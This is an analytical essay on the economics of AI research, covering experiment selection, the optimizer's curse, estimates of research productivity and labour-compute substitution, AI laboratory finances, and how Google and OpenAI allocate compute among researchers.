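AI reviewers could do this first cut cheaply if their rankings were better than random, but it is doubtful that they are at present. On a benchmark from Anthropic, nearly all the models tested were close to chance at predicting which AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

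If AI reviewers did reach ρ = 0.3, averaging ten of them would raise ρ to about 0.7, provided their errors were independent. But copies of one model probably make many of the same errors. If half of the error variance is common to all of them, averaging ten raises ρ to only 0.39, and adding more cannot raise it above 0.41. Improving the reviewer would usually be better than adding more copies.

Scannell and Bosley reach a similar conclusion about drug screening. In one example, a tenth of the candidates are good, and the passing score on each screen is one that a tenth of all candidates would reach. A single screen with a correlation of 0.9 with the outcome has to test 14 candidates to find one good one, while three screens in a row at 0.6 each have to test 70. An extra screen can lower the share of good candidates among those that pass if it mostly repeats an earlier screen and predicts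 the outcome poorly.

### Which experiment is worth running

The reason to run an experiment is that its result might change what the laboratory does, so picking the idea with the highest forecast is often the wrong way to choose one. Economists define the value of information as the expected payoff of deciding with the result minus the expected payoff of deciding without it.

A hypothetical laboratory is considering two changes to a $100 million training run. The safe change has a 90% chance of saving $2 million and a 10% chance of losing $2 million. The bold change has a 10% chance of saving $30 million and a 90% chance of losing $10 million. Without tests, the laboratory should adopt the safe change, which has an expected gain of $1.6 million, and reject the bold one, which has an expected loss of $6 million.

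A perfectly accurate test of the safe change is worth only $200,000, because it can only prevent an unlikely $2 million loss. The same test of the bold change is worth $3 million, because it has a one-in-ten chance of revealing a $30 million saving that the laboratory would otherwise miss. If each test costs $1 million, the laboratory should test only the bold change, even though that change will probably fail.

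If the test of the bold change gives the wrong answer a fifth of the time, the test's value drops from $3 million to $600,000. If it is wrong a quarter of the time, it is worth nothing, because the laboratory would have no reason to adopt the change even if the change passed. Radner and Stiglitz (1984) showed that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has no value for this reason. Azevedo and colleagues cite this result and show that it fails when tails are heavy enough, because even a poor test can then reveal an effect too large to ignore.

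Some experiments are valuable because they inform many later decisions. A laboratory might spend heavily on checking whether its small tests predict large runs, without directly improving any AI model. If what it learns raises ρ from 0.3 to 0.4, the gain from each later choice rises by a third in the one-test model.

A laboratory also has to decide how much to spend on new methods when it already has one that works. Statisticians call this the trade-off between exploring and exploiting, and study it with "bandit" problems, named after slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts, and each pull on an unfamiliar machine leaves one fewer for the best machine found so far.

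Suppose a laboratory's current method improves its models by 2 points a month. A new method has a 20% chance of adding 5 points a month and an 80% chance of adding nothing, and it takes a month of the laboratory's full effort to find out. Over a year, sticking with the current method gives 24 points. Trying the new one, and going back if it fails, gives 29.6 on average. But if the final training run is only two months away, the current method gives 4 points and trying the new one gives 3.6 on average.

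The case for exploring new methods depends on how long the laboratory has to use what it finds, and laboratories in a close race may explore too little. More researchers would help if labour were the limit, because some could explore while others refined the current method. If compute is the limit, the two groups still compete for the same chips.

### Why winning results disappoint

When a laboratory runs noisy tests of many changes and picks the one with the best result, that result probably overstates the change's true effect, because the laboratory is choosing partly for luck. Smith and Winkler (2006) prove in *The Optimizer's Curse* that this happens even when every estimate is unbiased.

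*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a post that explains the paper, gives an example in which every option is worth zero. The best-looking of three options seems better than it is by about 0.85 times the typical error, and the best-looking of 30 by about twice the typical error. If an AI laboratory tested 30 useless changes with a typical error of 1%, the best would appear to save about 2% of training compute, and if it tested 1,000, over 3%. A laboratory that added agents without improving its tests could therefore report ever larger discoveries while making no progress.

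In *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse*, Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026) ran eight new tests, with a median of 2.4 million users, of four popular website changes, such as rounded buttons, for which people had claimed large benefits. All eight estimates were substantially smaller than the original claims. Only two tests found a statistically significant effect in the expected direction, and one found a significant effect in the opposite direction. They think this is probably because many of the original tests had less than a 50% chance of detecting the true effect, so the results that stood out were mostly exaggerated.

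The standard remedy is to shrink each estimate towards what similar changes have usually achieved, with more shrinkage for noisier estimates. Suppose true effects average zero and typically vary by 1%. A change that appears to save 3% in a test with a typical error of 2% should count as saving 0.6%. A second change that appears to save 2% in a test with a typical error of 0.5% should count as saving 1.6%, so the laboratory should prefer the second change.

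Several readers of the post objected that the correction depends on a prior, an assumption about how large true effects usually are, and that it isn't obvious which prior to use. This is a serious problem for one-off decisions, but a laboratory with records of thousands of past tests can estimate the prior from them. If the records show heavy tails, it should shrink extreme results less, since an enormous effect is more likely to be real than a freak error. This is also how Bing could sensibly run smaller tests despite the replication failures. It would adopt only changes that did extremely well, without assuming that the true gains were as large as the measured ones.

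Repeating the test helps too, because the luck that made an idea look best in the first test doesn't carry over to the second. One commenter suggested trying hardest to disprove the option that looks best, then penalising any remaining uncertainty in the final choice. Laboratories do something like this when they retest promising changes at larger scale.

### Can taste replace experiments?

If AI systems became much better at judging ideas, a laboratory might need far fewer experiments, and a shortage of compute would matter less. A good researcher could have guessed the results of many experiments. If an AI system could reliably predict the results of 60 of every 100 planned experiments, the laboratory could skip those, and its compute would go two and a half times as far. The system could practise on records of old experiments with known results, and study more of them than any person could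 run in a career. It could also think for longer about each design, so that one run answers several questions.

The opposing view is that taste comes from running experiments. Researchers develop a sense of what works by making predictions and finding out that they were wrong. Much of this never gets written down, so a system could learn only part of it from logs and interviews. Taste also goes out of date. If a system's forecasts started at ρ = 0.6 and lost 0.1 every six months as methods changed, ρ would fall to 0.3 after a year and a half without new results. There are also few results to learn from for near-frontier experiments, which are the ones a laboratory would most like to avoid running.

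The history of drug discovery gives this view some support. Scannell and Bosley point out that in the most productive era of drug research, scientists tested few compounds and understood little about how they worked. But some of them observed the effects directly in patients, and theory could not have replaced those observations. Neural networks may be easier to reason about, since researchers can inspect every number inside them and rerun any experiment they have enough compute to repeat.

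The gain from better picking is also limited. With a fixed list of ideas, perfect taste gives at most 3.3 times the gain of ρ = 0.3 when the laboratory has one test, and less when it has many. Thinking up more ideas of the same kind does not help much either, because going from 10 to 1,000 only about doubles the gain under the bell curve. Defenders of reasoning can fairly reply that good researchers also improve the list itself, by noticing why an idea would fail and repairing it, or by combining two weak ideas into a strong one. The model sets no limit on the gain from these improvements.

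Both sides could accept that taste is learned from experiments and also reduces how many are needed. They disagree about how many experiments it takes to learn, and how far lessons from small or old models carry over to new ones. Reasoning should replace the most tests in work such as tuning small models, where each test takes little compute and results are plentiful. It will probably replace fewer of the tests that need a lot of compute. This fits the view of the researchers Forethought interviewed, who expected compute to still hold back progress even with abundant research labour. If lessons from small models carried over well, that expectation would be too pessimistic.

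## Statistical estimates from past research

The theory does not determine the values of three parameters: the parallelisation penalty λ, the effect φ of past progress on further progress, and the elasticity of substitution σ between research labour and experiment compute. Economists have tried to estimate them from the history of fields where they could measure both research effort and results. With one partial exception, AI laboratories publish too little about themselves for such estimates, so most of the evidence comes from computer chips, crops, chess programs and other software.

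### Eighteen times the researchers for the same rate of progress

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) tested whether a constant number of researchers can keep a technology improving by a constant percentage each year. Their best example is the computer chip, where the number of transistors doubled about every two years for decades. They found that keeping up this pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

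Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) explain the count in the working paper that preceded the article. They added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip equipment, then divided by the average pay of highly educated workers. A company that spent $10 million on research when such a worker earned $100,000 counts as 100 researchers, even if half the money went on equipment. By this measure, research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. They assumed chip density grew at a steady 35% a year, so progress per researcher fell 18-fold, halving about every ten years.

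The size of the fall depends on whose spending counts. If each company's spending counts in proportion to its share of semiconductor patents, the fall is 8-fold. If only Intel's and AMD's spending counts, it is 352-fold, because Intel accounted for just 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971 and grew much faster than the industry. An estimate of returns based on OpenAI's headcount since its founding would have the same problem. Laboratories learn from one another, so the relevant number of researchers is probably much larger than one company's staff and has probably grown more slowly.

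Research productivity also fell in most of the other cases. In the US economy as a whole, research effort rose 23-fold from the 1930s while progress per researcher fell 41-fold. Research productivity also fell for corn, soybean and wheat yields, though one of two measures for cotton improved. Among 469 listed companies followed over three decades, it fell about ninefold on average and rose in 12% of them. Clancy's *Are ideas getting harder to find?* reviewed the debate that followed and found considerable agreement about what the data show, despite strong disagreement about how to interpret them.

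The estimates of falling research productivity may mean that each line of research is eventually exhausted while new ones keep opening, as reasoning models did for AI after years of work on plain language models. Bloom and colleagues answer that figures for the whole economy include new lines and still show a decline. This answer is more convincing for a country than for a young field. In some of their own data on cancer research, productivity rose for about a decade before it fell.

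Falling productivity per researcher is also a poor reason to stop hiring. Chips had one of the steeper declines, yet by the paper's estimate they had the mildest tendency for ideas to get harder to find. Progress per researcher fell so fast because the industry kept adding researchers, which was worthwhile because demand for better chips was growing quickly. With λ set to 1, the chip data imply that one extra percentage point of growth in research effort eventually adds five points to the growth of chip density. The same extra point adds only about 0.3 points to productivity growth in the US economy.

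### Why the record fixes a ratio but not λ

These estimates do not measure crowding, because Bloom and colleagues assumed there was none. They set λ to 1 because measuring effort by spending already gives weaker researchers less weight if they earn less, duplication may decrease when a field grows gradually, and economists do not agree on another value. They add that a lower λ would shrink the decline but not remove it. At λ = 0.5, the 18-fold rise in effort counts as only about a fourfold rise. Setting λ to 1 is reasonable for a paper about whether ideas are getting harder to find, but a laboratory needs an estimate of λ to predict what doubling its team would achieve this year.

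The difficulty is that research effort and technology usually grow together. If both grow at steady rates, the Jones equation requires that

λ ÷ (1 − φ) = growth of technology ÷ growth of research effort

For chips, the right-hand side is 35% divided by about 7%, or 5. But many pairs of λ and φ give a ratio of 5. An industry with no crowding, where ideas get somewhat harder to find (λ = 1, φ = 0.8), would have the same record as one with severe crowding, where ideas barely get harder to find (λ = 0.4, φ = 0.92), if research effort grew 7% a year in both.

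If each industry doubled its staff overnight, progress would become twice as fast in the one without crowding but only 1.3 times as fast in the crowded one. In both, chips would eventually be 32 times as dense as they would otherwise have been, which is five extra doublings. The industry without crowding would gain half of those doublings after about eight years, and the crowded one after about 22. So the ratio determines how much a larger workforce eventually achieves, while λ also determines how soon.

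*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) shows how severe this problem is in practice. In the American data, the correlation between research effort and productivity is 0.974, so 67 years of observations carry about as much information on λ and φ separately as three years would if effort and productivity were uncorrelated. The paper's best estimate of λ is 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82, so the data cannot rule out λ = 0, at which researchers would have no effect on productivity. Nobody believes λ is 0, but the evidence against it has to come from outside this series.

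The ratio still matters a great deal for AI. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and doubling algorithmic efficiency lets a laboratory run twice as many of them on the same chips. If compute for experiments is not a limit, progress speeds up over time when the ratio is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1.

### Chess engines and other software

A better estimate of λ requires a field where effort rose and fell instead of rising smoothly. Erdil and colleagues found one in Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test proposed changes by having versions of the program play each other on a public platform. The platform records how many tests finish each day. They measured output by converting gains in playing strength between 2013 and 2024 into equivalent savings in computing time.

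They estimate λ at 0.39 (standard error 0.08), so doubling the number of tests makes progress about 1.3 times as fast. The ratio of λ to 1 − φ is 0.83. Here the data do favour an effect of effort on progress (p = 0.004). But when they fitted the model to the first 80% of the data, it predicted the rest only slightly better than a model that ignored the number of tests. Developers may also run more tests when the program has just taken a promising direction, as it did when it adopted a neural network in 2020. If so, some of the apparent effect of testing on progress would arise because good prospects lead to more testing.

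This λ is also not quite the one a laboratory would want when deciding whether to hire, because it doesn't measure the effect of adding programmers while the number of tests stays the same. Its input is tests, which take both people's ideas and computing power, so it measures the effect of increasing both together.

For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over several years. In computer vision, for example, the compute needed for a given performance halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. They measured effort by the number of people who published papers on each subject. These data are too sparse for ordinary statistics, so they started with very broad assumptions about each parameter and updated them using the observed growth.

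| Field | Measure of effort | λ (90% range) | λ ÷ (1 − φ) (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US productivity | Research spending ÷ wages | 1.3 (0 to 2.7) | 0.25 (0.16 to 0.34) |
| Stockfish | Tests per day | 0.39 (0.26 to 0.52) | 0.83 (0.6 to 1.1) |
| Computer vision | Authors | 1.4 (0.3 to 6.0) | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors | 1.5 (0.3 to 6.7) | 1.6 (0.5 to 3.7) |
| Logic (SAT) solvers | Authors | 2.1 (0.4 to 11.3) | 3.5 (1.3 to 6.9) |
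| Linear programming | Authors | 1.3 (0.2 to 5.8) | 1.1 (0.2 to 3.1) |

The ranges in the first two rows are approximate, calculated from standard errors, and the American ratio assumes that λ is above zero. The table again shows that the ratio is much easier to estimate than λ. For computer vision, the starting assumptions allowed ratios from 0.03 to 37.5, and one observed growth rate narrowed this to between 0.8 and 2.4. The range for λ still spans a factor of twenty, from severe crowding to researchers making each other several times more productive.

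Estimated ratios are above 1 in most software fields, which would support self-sustaining progress, but there is reason to think they are too high. The computer vision estimate is close to the 1.45 obtained by dividing growth in efficiency by growth in authors. For Stockfish, the same division gives 2.4, nearly three times the fuller model's estimate. The computer vision estimate could be as far off, and there are no finer data to check it.

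The other reason is that vision researchers had far more computing power for experiments in 2022 than in 2012, and the calculation attributes all of the resulting progress to authors. If labour deserves half the credit, as Davidson and Houlden assume, the ratio would fall from 1.4 to 0.7, from above the threshold to below it. Adding authors without adding chips could therefore achieve much less than the table suggests.

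### Large teams and large laboratories

Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) compared small and large teams in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, using more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. They counted a work as disruptive if later authors cited it without citing the work it had built on. Small teams tended to produce disruptive work, and large teams to develop existing ideas. The difference persisted when the same people moved between small and large teams.

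Data on team size do not show that a laboratory loses originality as it grows. Fourie (2026) points out in *AI and the Research Team* that a laboratory can grow by running more projects with teams of the same size, as well as by adding authors to each paper. A laboratory with 4,000 researchers, for example, can organise them into 800 teams of five. Large teams may also do more development because development needs more people. Refining a language model for release takes specialists in data, hardware and testing, while one person can try out a new optimiser. None of these data show what would have happened if the same laboratory, with the same problems and equipment, had employed more people.

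AI makes author counts even less informative, because agents do research without appearing as authors. In Fourie's model, AI makes each project cheaper, so laboratories take on more work and at first need more people to do the parts AI cannot. At the paper's benchmark values, the number of people peaks when AI does about 93% of the tasks, then falls as AI does more. The model implies that at the peak, the laboratory does 88 times as much work as before with 6.5 times as many people, so someone counting authors would miss most of the growth.

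There is little sign of either phase so far. Fourie followed 2,279 lead researchers through 2025 and found no detectable link between changes in their number of co-authors and how much of their work is physical and therefore beyond software. He expected no link yet, because few scientists were using coding agents before the end of that year.

### When labour grows and compute does not

The estimates so far treat research effort as one quantity. To separate labour from compute, economists often use a function with a constant elasticity of substitution:

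effort = [γ × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

K is experiment compute, L is research labour, and γ is the weight on compute. The formula is undefined at σ = 1, so economists use K^γ × L^(1 − γ) instead. Effort replaces labour alone in the Jones equation.

Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit of each input and equal weights, then increases its labour tenfold without adding chips. At σ = 0.5 the exponents are −1, so effort is 1 ÷ (0.5/K + 0.5/L). With K = 1 and L = 10, that is 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8. Adding more labour shrinks only the labour term, now 0.05, while the chip term stays at 0.5, so effort never rises above 2.

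| Labour, with compute fixed | σ = 2.58 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 | σ near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 10 times | 4.6 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 1,000 times | 330 | 32 | just under 2 | 1 |

The value of σ hardly matters when a team doubles, unless it is near zero, but it is the most important term in the formula for a thousandfold increase, which only AI agents could provide.

Crowding reduces the gains further. At λ = 0.4, the 4.6-fold rise in effort makes progress only 1.8 times as fast, and the 1.8-fold rise in effort makes it 1.3 times as fast. The gains also depend on the weight on compute, which equals compute's share of research spending at the starting point if the laboratory has chosen the cheapest mix. When that share is 80% and σ is 0.5, adding labour alone can raise effort by at most a quarter.

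### Four laboratories and two answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method assumes that each laboratory picks the cheapest combination of staff and chips for the research it wants to do. If chips became half as expensive relative to salaries, a laboratory with σ = 2.58 would use about six times as much compute per employee. At σ = 0.5 it would use 1.4 times as much, and at σ near zero it would barely change the mix. So they could estimate σ by comparing compute per employee with relative prices across companies and years.

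The data are rough. Headcounts include sales and office staff, many salaries come from job advertisements and websites such as Glassdoor, and the chips each company used are guesses. The paper reports 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, but the periods it lists add up to 25 company-years.

With raw compute as the input, the estimate of σ was 2.58, which implies that labour and compute are strong substitutes. A second model instead used the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run, because a laboratory that trains larger models may also need larger tests. This gave an estimate of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

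The models disagree because compute became much cheaper while near-frontier experiments became much more expensive. Suppose that over some period the price of compute fell by 90% relative to salaries, the largest training run grew 1,000-fold, and laboratories raised their compute per employee 400-fold. If experiments are measured by raw compute, laboratories bought far more of an input that had become cheaper, which implies σ of about 2.6. If only near-frontier experiments count, each one became 100 times as expensive relative to salaries, yet laboratories still ran 40% as many per employee. This suggests they could not do without these experiments, and implies σ of about 0.2.

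Whitfill and Wu also checked whether their results depended on particular data or methods.

| Data or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate outside changes in pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Their description of the results as qualitatively similar throughout overstates the robustness of the raw-compute model. With different compute prices, its σ drops below 1, so labour and compute become complements. The practical change is smaller than the word "complements" suggests, since at σ = 0.89 and equal weights, a tenfold increase in labour still raises effort by a factor of 2.9. The estimate for 2020 onwards also leaves open whether labour and compute are substitutes or complements, because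 its standard error is 0.67.

Better algorithms could also cause error. If they make experiments cheaper as well as final training runs, the true price of an experiment on a model of given ability fell faster than the price of chips. If algorithmic efficiency rose as fast as chips became cheaper relative to salaries, correcting for this would lower the raw-compute estimate from 2.58 to about 1.8. The near-frontier estimate would not change, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for the experiment and the full run in the same proportion.

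The method also works only if laboratories can freely choose their mix of inputs at market prices. Some obtained chips through deals with investors, and many pay their staff partly in shares that have risen sharply in value. A company that can't train new staff quickly enough may buy chips instead. In the data, this would look like a willingness to substitute compute for labour.

### Were near-frontier experiments ever the limit?

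A more basic problem with the near-frontier estimate is that it assumes a constant number of experiments. The model calculates this number by dividing research compute by training compute and multiplying by a constant for how well small tests predict large runs. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for experiment compute, so they took the ratio from one press report, which said OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. They acknowledge in a footnote that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

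The assumption also changes what the regression measures. The dependent variable, research compute per employee, is now one-third of training compute divided by headcount. Training compute is also an explanatory variable, so it cancels out and leaves only headcount to explain. The estimate of σ near zero then means only that headcount did not vary much with relative prices after controlling for training compute. It does not measure how many experiments laboratories ran or how much they needed them. The model explains 98% of the variation, but this close fit is unimpressive for the same reason.

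Whitfill and Wu offer one argument for preferring the near-frontier model. If the raw-compute model were correct, adding training compute to it should not change the estimate of σ, but the estimate changed completely. A large change is not surprising, however, because the added variable is also the main ingredient of the variable being explained. This would be a good test with separate data on experiments. The raw-compute estimate has a similar weakness, because its "research compute" is also training compute divided by three. The estimate mostly reflects companies training much larger models as chips got cheaper, which they might have done for reasons unrelated to research needs.

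Even the figure of a third is doubtful. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, which would leave enough compute for nine full-size runs instead of a third of one. The two figures may be based on different distinctions between training and experiments, but a 27-fold difference in the number of experiments shows how little anyone outside the laboratories knows about this input.

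A separate argument about near-frontier experiments does not depend on these data. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the industry had enough chips for fewer and fewer experiments close to the size of the largest run. If such experiments had been the main limit on algorithmic progress, that progress should have slowed, but proponents of this argument see no sign that it did.

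The usual reply is that each laboratory raised its budgets for training runs and experiments together. A company that once spent $1 million on a training run could spend another $500,000 on 500 tests, each a thousandth of the size. When its training run costs $100 million, it can still run 500 such tests for $50 million. Near-frontier experiments could then have been essential all along without becoming scarcer for that company. Defenders of the original argument answer that laboratories increased their largest runs faster than their total compute, so even a single company now has the compute for fewer tests at a given fraction of its largest run's size. Settling this would take yearly figures for both budgets, which the laboratories have not published.

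The reply shows that near-frontier experiments could have mattered, but it creates a problem for the idea that extra labour is useless without more of them. If the number of experiments stayed constant and σ was near zero, research effort also stayed constant, however many people the laboratories hired. Efficiency could then have kept growing at a steady percentage rate only if ideas were not getting harder to find. That would make AI very different from chips, crops and most of the other cases that Bloom and colleagues studied. It seems more likely that the extra researchers contributed something, or that laboratories learned to get more from small tests. Whitfill and Wu's model assumes that the usefulness of small tests does not change. If a test at a thousandth of full size became as informative as one at a hundredth had been, laboratories could run ten times as many useful experiments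 with the same compute.

So σ is probably not close to zero over the range laboratories have experienced. This does not show that labour and compute are good substitutes, and it gives little guidance about the effect of a thousandfold increase in labour. In September 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* still cited Whitfill and Wu as the existing estimate and called their findings inconclusive, partly because nobody has established whether the need for experiment compute grows with the size of training runs.

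According to the same paper, total research spending would be hard to use even if laboratories published it for every year. Bloom and colleagues could divide spending by wages because they wanted to express it as a number of researchers. But an AI laboratory spends much of its money on chips, and the price of a given amount of computing falls quickly while salaries do not. Dividing all its spending by wages would therefore understate how much its research inputs had grown and make the returns to research look better than they were.

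## Company records: staff, computing power and who receives it

Company accounts can replace some of the guesses behind those estimates. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese AI companies, published detailed finances when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and Anthropic filed papers for its share sale that October. For OpenAI, outsiders still rely on documents that investors received in 2024 and that journalists have seen.

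### How much research compute goes into released models

Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. It based its estimate of total spending on press reports of $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute. The $1 billion was an accounting charge for costs that OpenAI spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts actual research spending at $2 billion and the total at $5 billion.

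For the final runs, it estimated the cost of renting chips for each model that OpenAI released or announced over about a year. The biggest was GPT-4.5, which used an estimated 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low figures gives $130 million, and the high ones $1.2 billion. The central estimate for all the models was about $500 million. Even $1.2 billion would be less than a quarter of total spending, so it is fairly safe to say that final runs took a minority of it, but the exact share is uncertain.

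Anthropic's filing gives some indication of how reliable leaked figures are. Epoch AI had estimated from press reports that the company's 2025 costs were $9.7 billion, including $6.8 billion for compute. The revenue and operating loss in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* imply costs of about $12.7 billion, and thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quotes $7.3 billion for compute. The leaked figures were close on compute but far too low on other costs, perhaps partly because the leaked loss excluded depreciation.

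Denain and Wu repeated the calculation for MiniMax and Z.ai, taking total research compute from the listing documents. They estimated how many arithmetic operations each released model's final training run took, divided by the number a chip achieves in an hour, and multiplied by the hourly rental price to get the run's cost. They matched each period of spending with models released a quarter later.

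| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share would be about 12%, but this figure is too low because the total still includes research on Hailuo. Z.ai's total omits hardware the company owns, so its true share may be below 12%.

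The rest of the money paid for experiments, but also for generating synthetic training data and training models that the companies never released. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because chips sit idle between runs and while engineers fix failed jobs. If OpenAI got half as much computation per dollar from its other research as from its final runs, the 90% of spending that went to other research would have bought about 82% of the computation.

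### People and chips in the budget

Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. These totals include sales and office staff, so compute per researcher is higher than compute per employee.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic used at least $1.2 billion of compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2025. At an annual rate, that is about $2.5 million for each of the 940 people employed at the start of the year, or rather less counting new hires. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If research still used about two-thirds of it, as in the first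 half of 2026, research compute had reached about $5 million a year per employee.

Anthropic increased its staff more than fivefold while roughly doubling its research compute per person, so its record can't show what would happen to a laboratory that hired as quickly without buying more chips.

Not all the companies have published headcounts, but they can be compared by dividing research compute by staff costs. Anthropic's revenue and operating loss imply total costs of about $17 billion in the first half of 2026. Subtracting all compute costs, and about $3.1 billion for partner fees and marketing, leaves at most $4.9 billion for staff and everything else. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai come from Epoch AI's reading of their listing documents.

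| Company and period | Research compute | Staff costs | Research compute per dollar of staff costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.9 billion | at most $4.9 billion | at least $1.20 |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $48 million | $3.00 |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $72 million | $2.50 |

Epoch AI gives almost the same sum for MiniMax over nine months as Denain and Wu give over twelve, so one of the periods is probably wrong. If the longer period is right, the ratio is about $2.20.

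The Chinese companies' higher ratios partly reflect lower pay. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn $100,000 to $200,000 a year at DeepSeek, compared with about $350,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic. If average staff costs at MiniMax and Z.ai were in DeepSeek's range, each employee had roughly $200,000 to $600,000 of research compute a year, while an Anthropic employee had several times as much.

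Epoch AI estimates that between August and December 2025, OpenAI spent about $1 billion on staff pay and $4 billion on the compute that served users. Epoch AI also reports that the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

At MiniMax and Z.ai, compute made up about 70% to 75% of the combined cost of research compute and staff. If the share is 75% and σ is 0.5, the formula that combines labour and compute implies that extra labour alone could raise research effort by at most a third. If the share is 55%, the lowest consistent with Anthropic's figures, the maximum increase would be about 80%.

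AI agents blur the distinction between labour and compute, since a laboratory pays for their work as compute. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Anthropic's own use of Claude, valued at the prices customers pay, first exceeded its monthly staff costs, excluding share-based pay, in April 2026. The chips cost far less, because Anthropic keeps about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs. If its own use resembles that of its customers, running the agents cost about 15% as much as the staff. Some of its research compute is therefore research labour, and less of the total went to experiments than the table suggests.

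### How Google and OpenAI share out their chips

Few researchers receive close to the average amount of compute. At Google Brain, one of Google's two main AI laboratories until 2023, researchers had credits to spend on chips, and the price changed with demand. Anna Goldie, who worked there, recalls in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit* that some people pooled their credits and used those of teammates who were asleep or on holiday.

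Such a market rewards people who use chips at quiet times and can persuade colleagues to join them. It also lets researchers test ideas that no manager likes. However, large experiments are hard to arrange. If 1,000 researchers hold equal credits, a test that needs 5% of the chips requires the credits of 50 people. Prices also reflect how much researchers want the chips, which may differ from how useful the results would be to the company.

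This was less of a problem when models were small. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, Google concentrated on large language models, and in 2023 it merged Brain with DeepMind, which had a more top-down structure. Individual researchers still have a pool of chips, but fewer are available while the company trains a large model, says Andrew Dai, who left to found a start-up.

Setting priorities centrally lets a company run experiments that no group of volunteers could pay for, and keeps several teams from running the same test. It also favors work that leaders expect to use soon. According to Dai, researchers who want more compute often choose short-term questions whose answers might go into the next version of Gemini, Google's main model. Tom McGrath, who left in 2023, says researchers get compute and promotion for joining the main project and no chips if they stay out. An idea that needs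 two years of trials can easily lose out under this system, even if it would eventually be worth more.

At OpenAI, researchers apply to top executives for computing credits, according to *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* in The Irish Times. This works well if the executives have good research taste and enough time to use it. But an executive who misjudges a field will misjudge every proposal in it, whereas in a market a few people who disagree can still back those proposals. People close to OpenAI said that researchers outside language models often had requests refused or received too little compute to validate their ideas. An undersized grant may be worse than a refusal. If a clear result takes 100 chips for a week, giving ten chips each to ten projects for that week may produce no usable result, while giving all 100 to one project would.

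Researchers also compete with paying customers for compute. Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". It does not disclose how it decides the split, and it says that customers want more than it can supply. In the first half of 2026, it earned about $6.80 for every dollar of compute that served customers. An experiment that uses $1 million of compute could cost up to $6.8 million in lost sales if the company could have sold that capacity at its average return. Commercial success pays for more chips, but it can also make experiments harder to justify.

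### Paused projects and departures

Dai says that a large training run led Google to pause some research projects for about a quarter in 2024, and that some people abandoned their work. Adding researchers to those projects would not have allowed more experiments during the pause. Compute clearly limited research in this case, though Google had the chips and chose to use them for the large run, which it judged more important.

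Dai noticed that Gemini could not identify who was winning a board game from a photograph. He wanted to work on the problem but left Google after concluding that he would never get enough compute for it there. Ioannis Antonoglou, who had worked on Gemini, thought the company was giving too little compute to post-training, the stage that refines a model after its main training. He and a colleague believed reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, was the next major area to explore, and they left in 2024 to found a start-up. Google offered Goldie more compute to stay, but she declined, and she says her new company has about as much as Google had offered.

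At OpenAI, Jerry Tworek, who led work on reasoning, wanted to study how a model could keep learning from new data without forgetting what it knew. People close to him say the company's leaders rejected his requests for compute and staff, and that he reached a stand-off with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. People familiar with the dispute say Pachocki thought OpenAI's existing language-model architecture was more promising than Tworek's approach. Tworek left in January 2026. The dispute may have involved a bad decision about compute, or it may have been an ordinary scientific disagreement.

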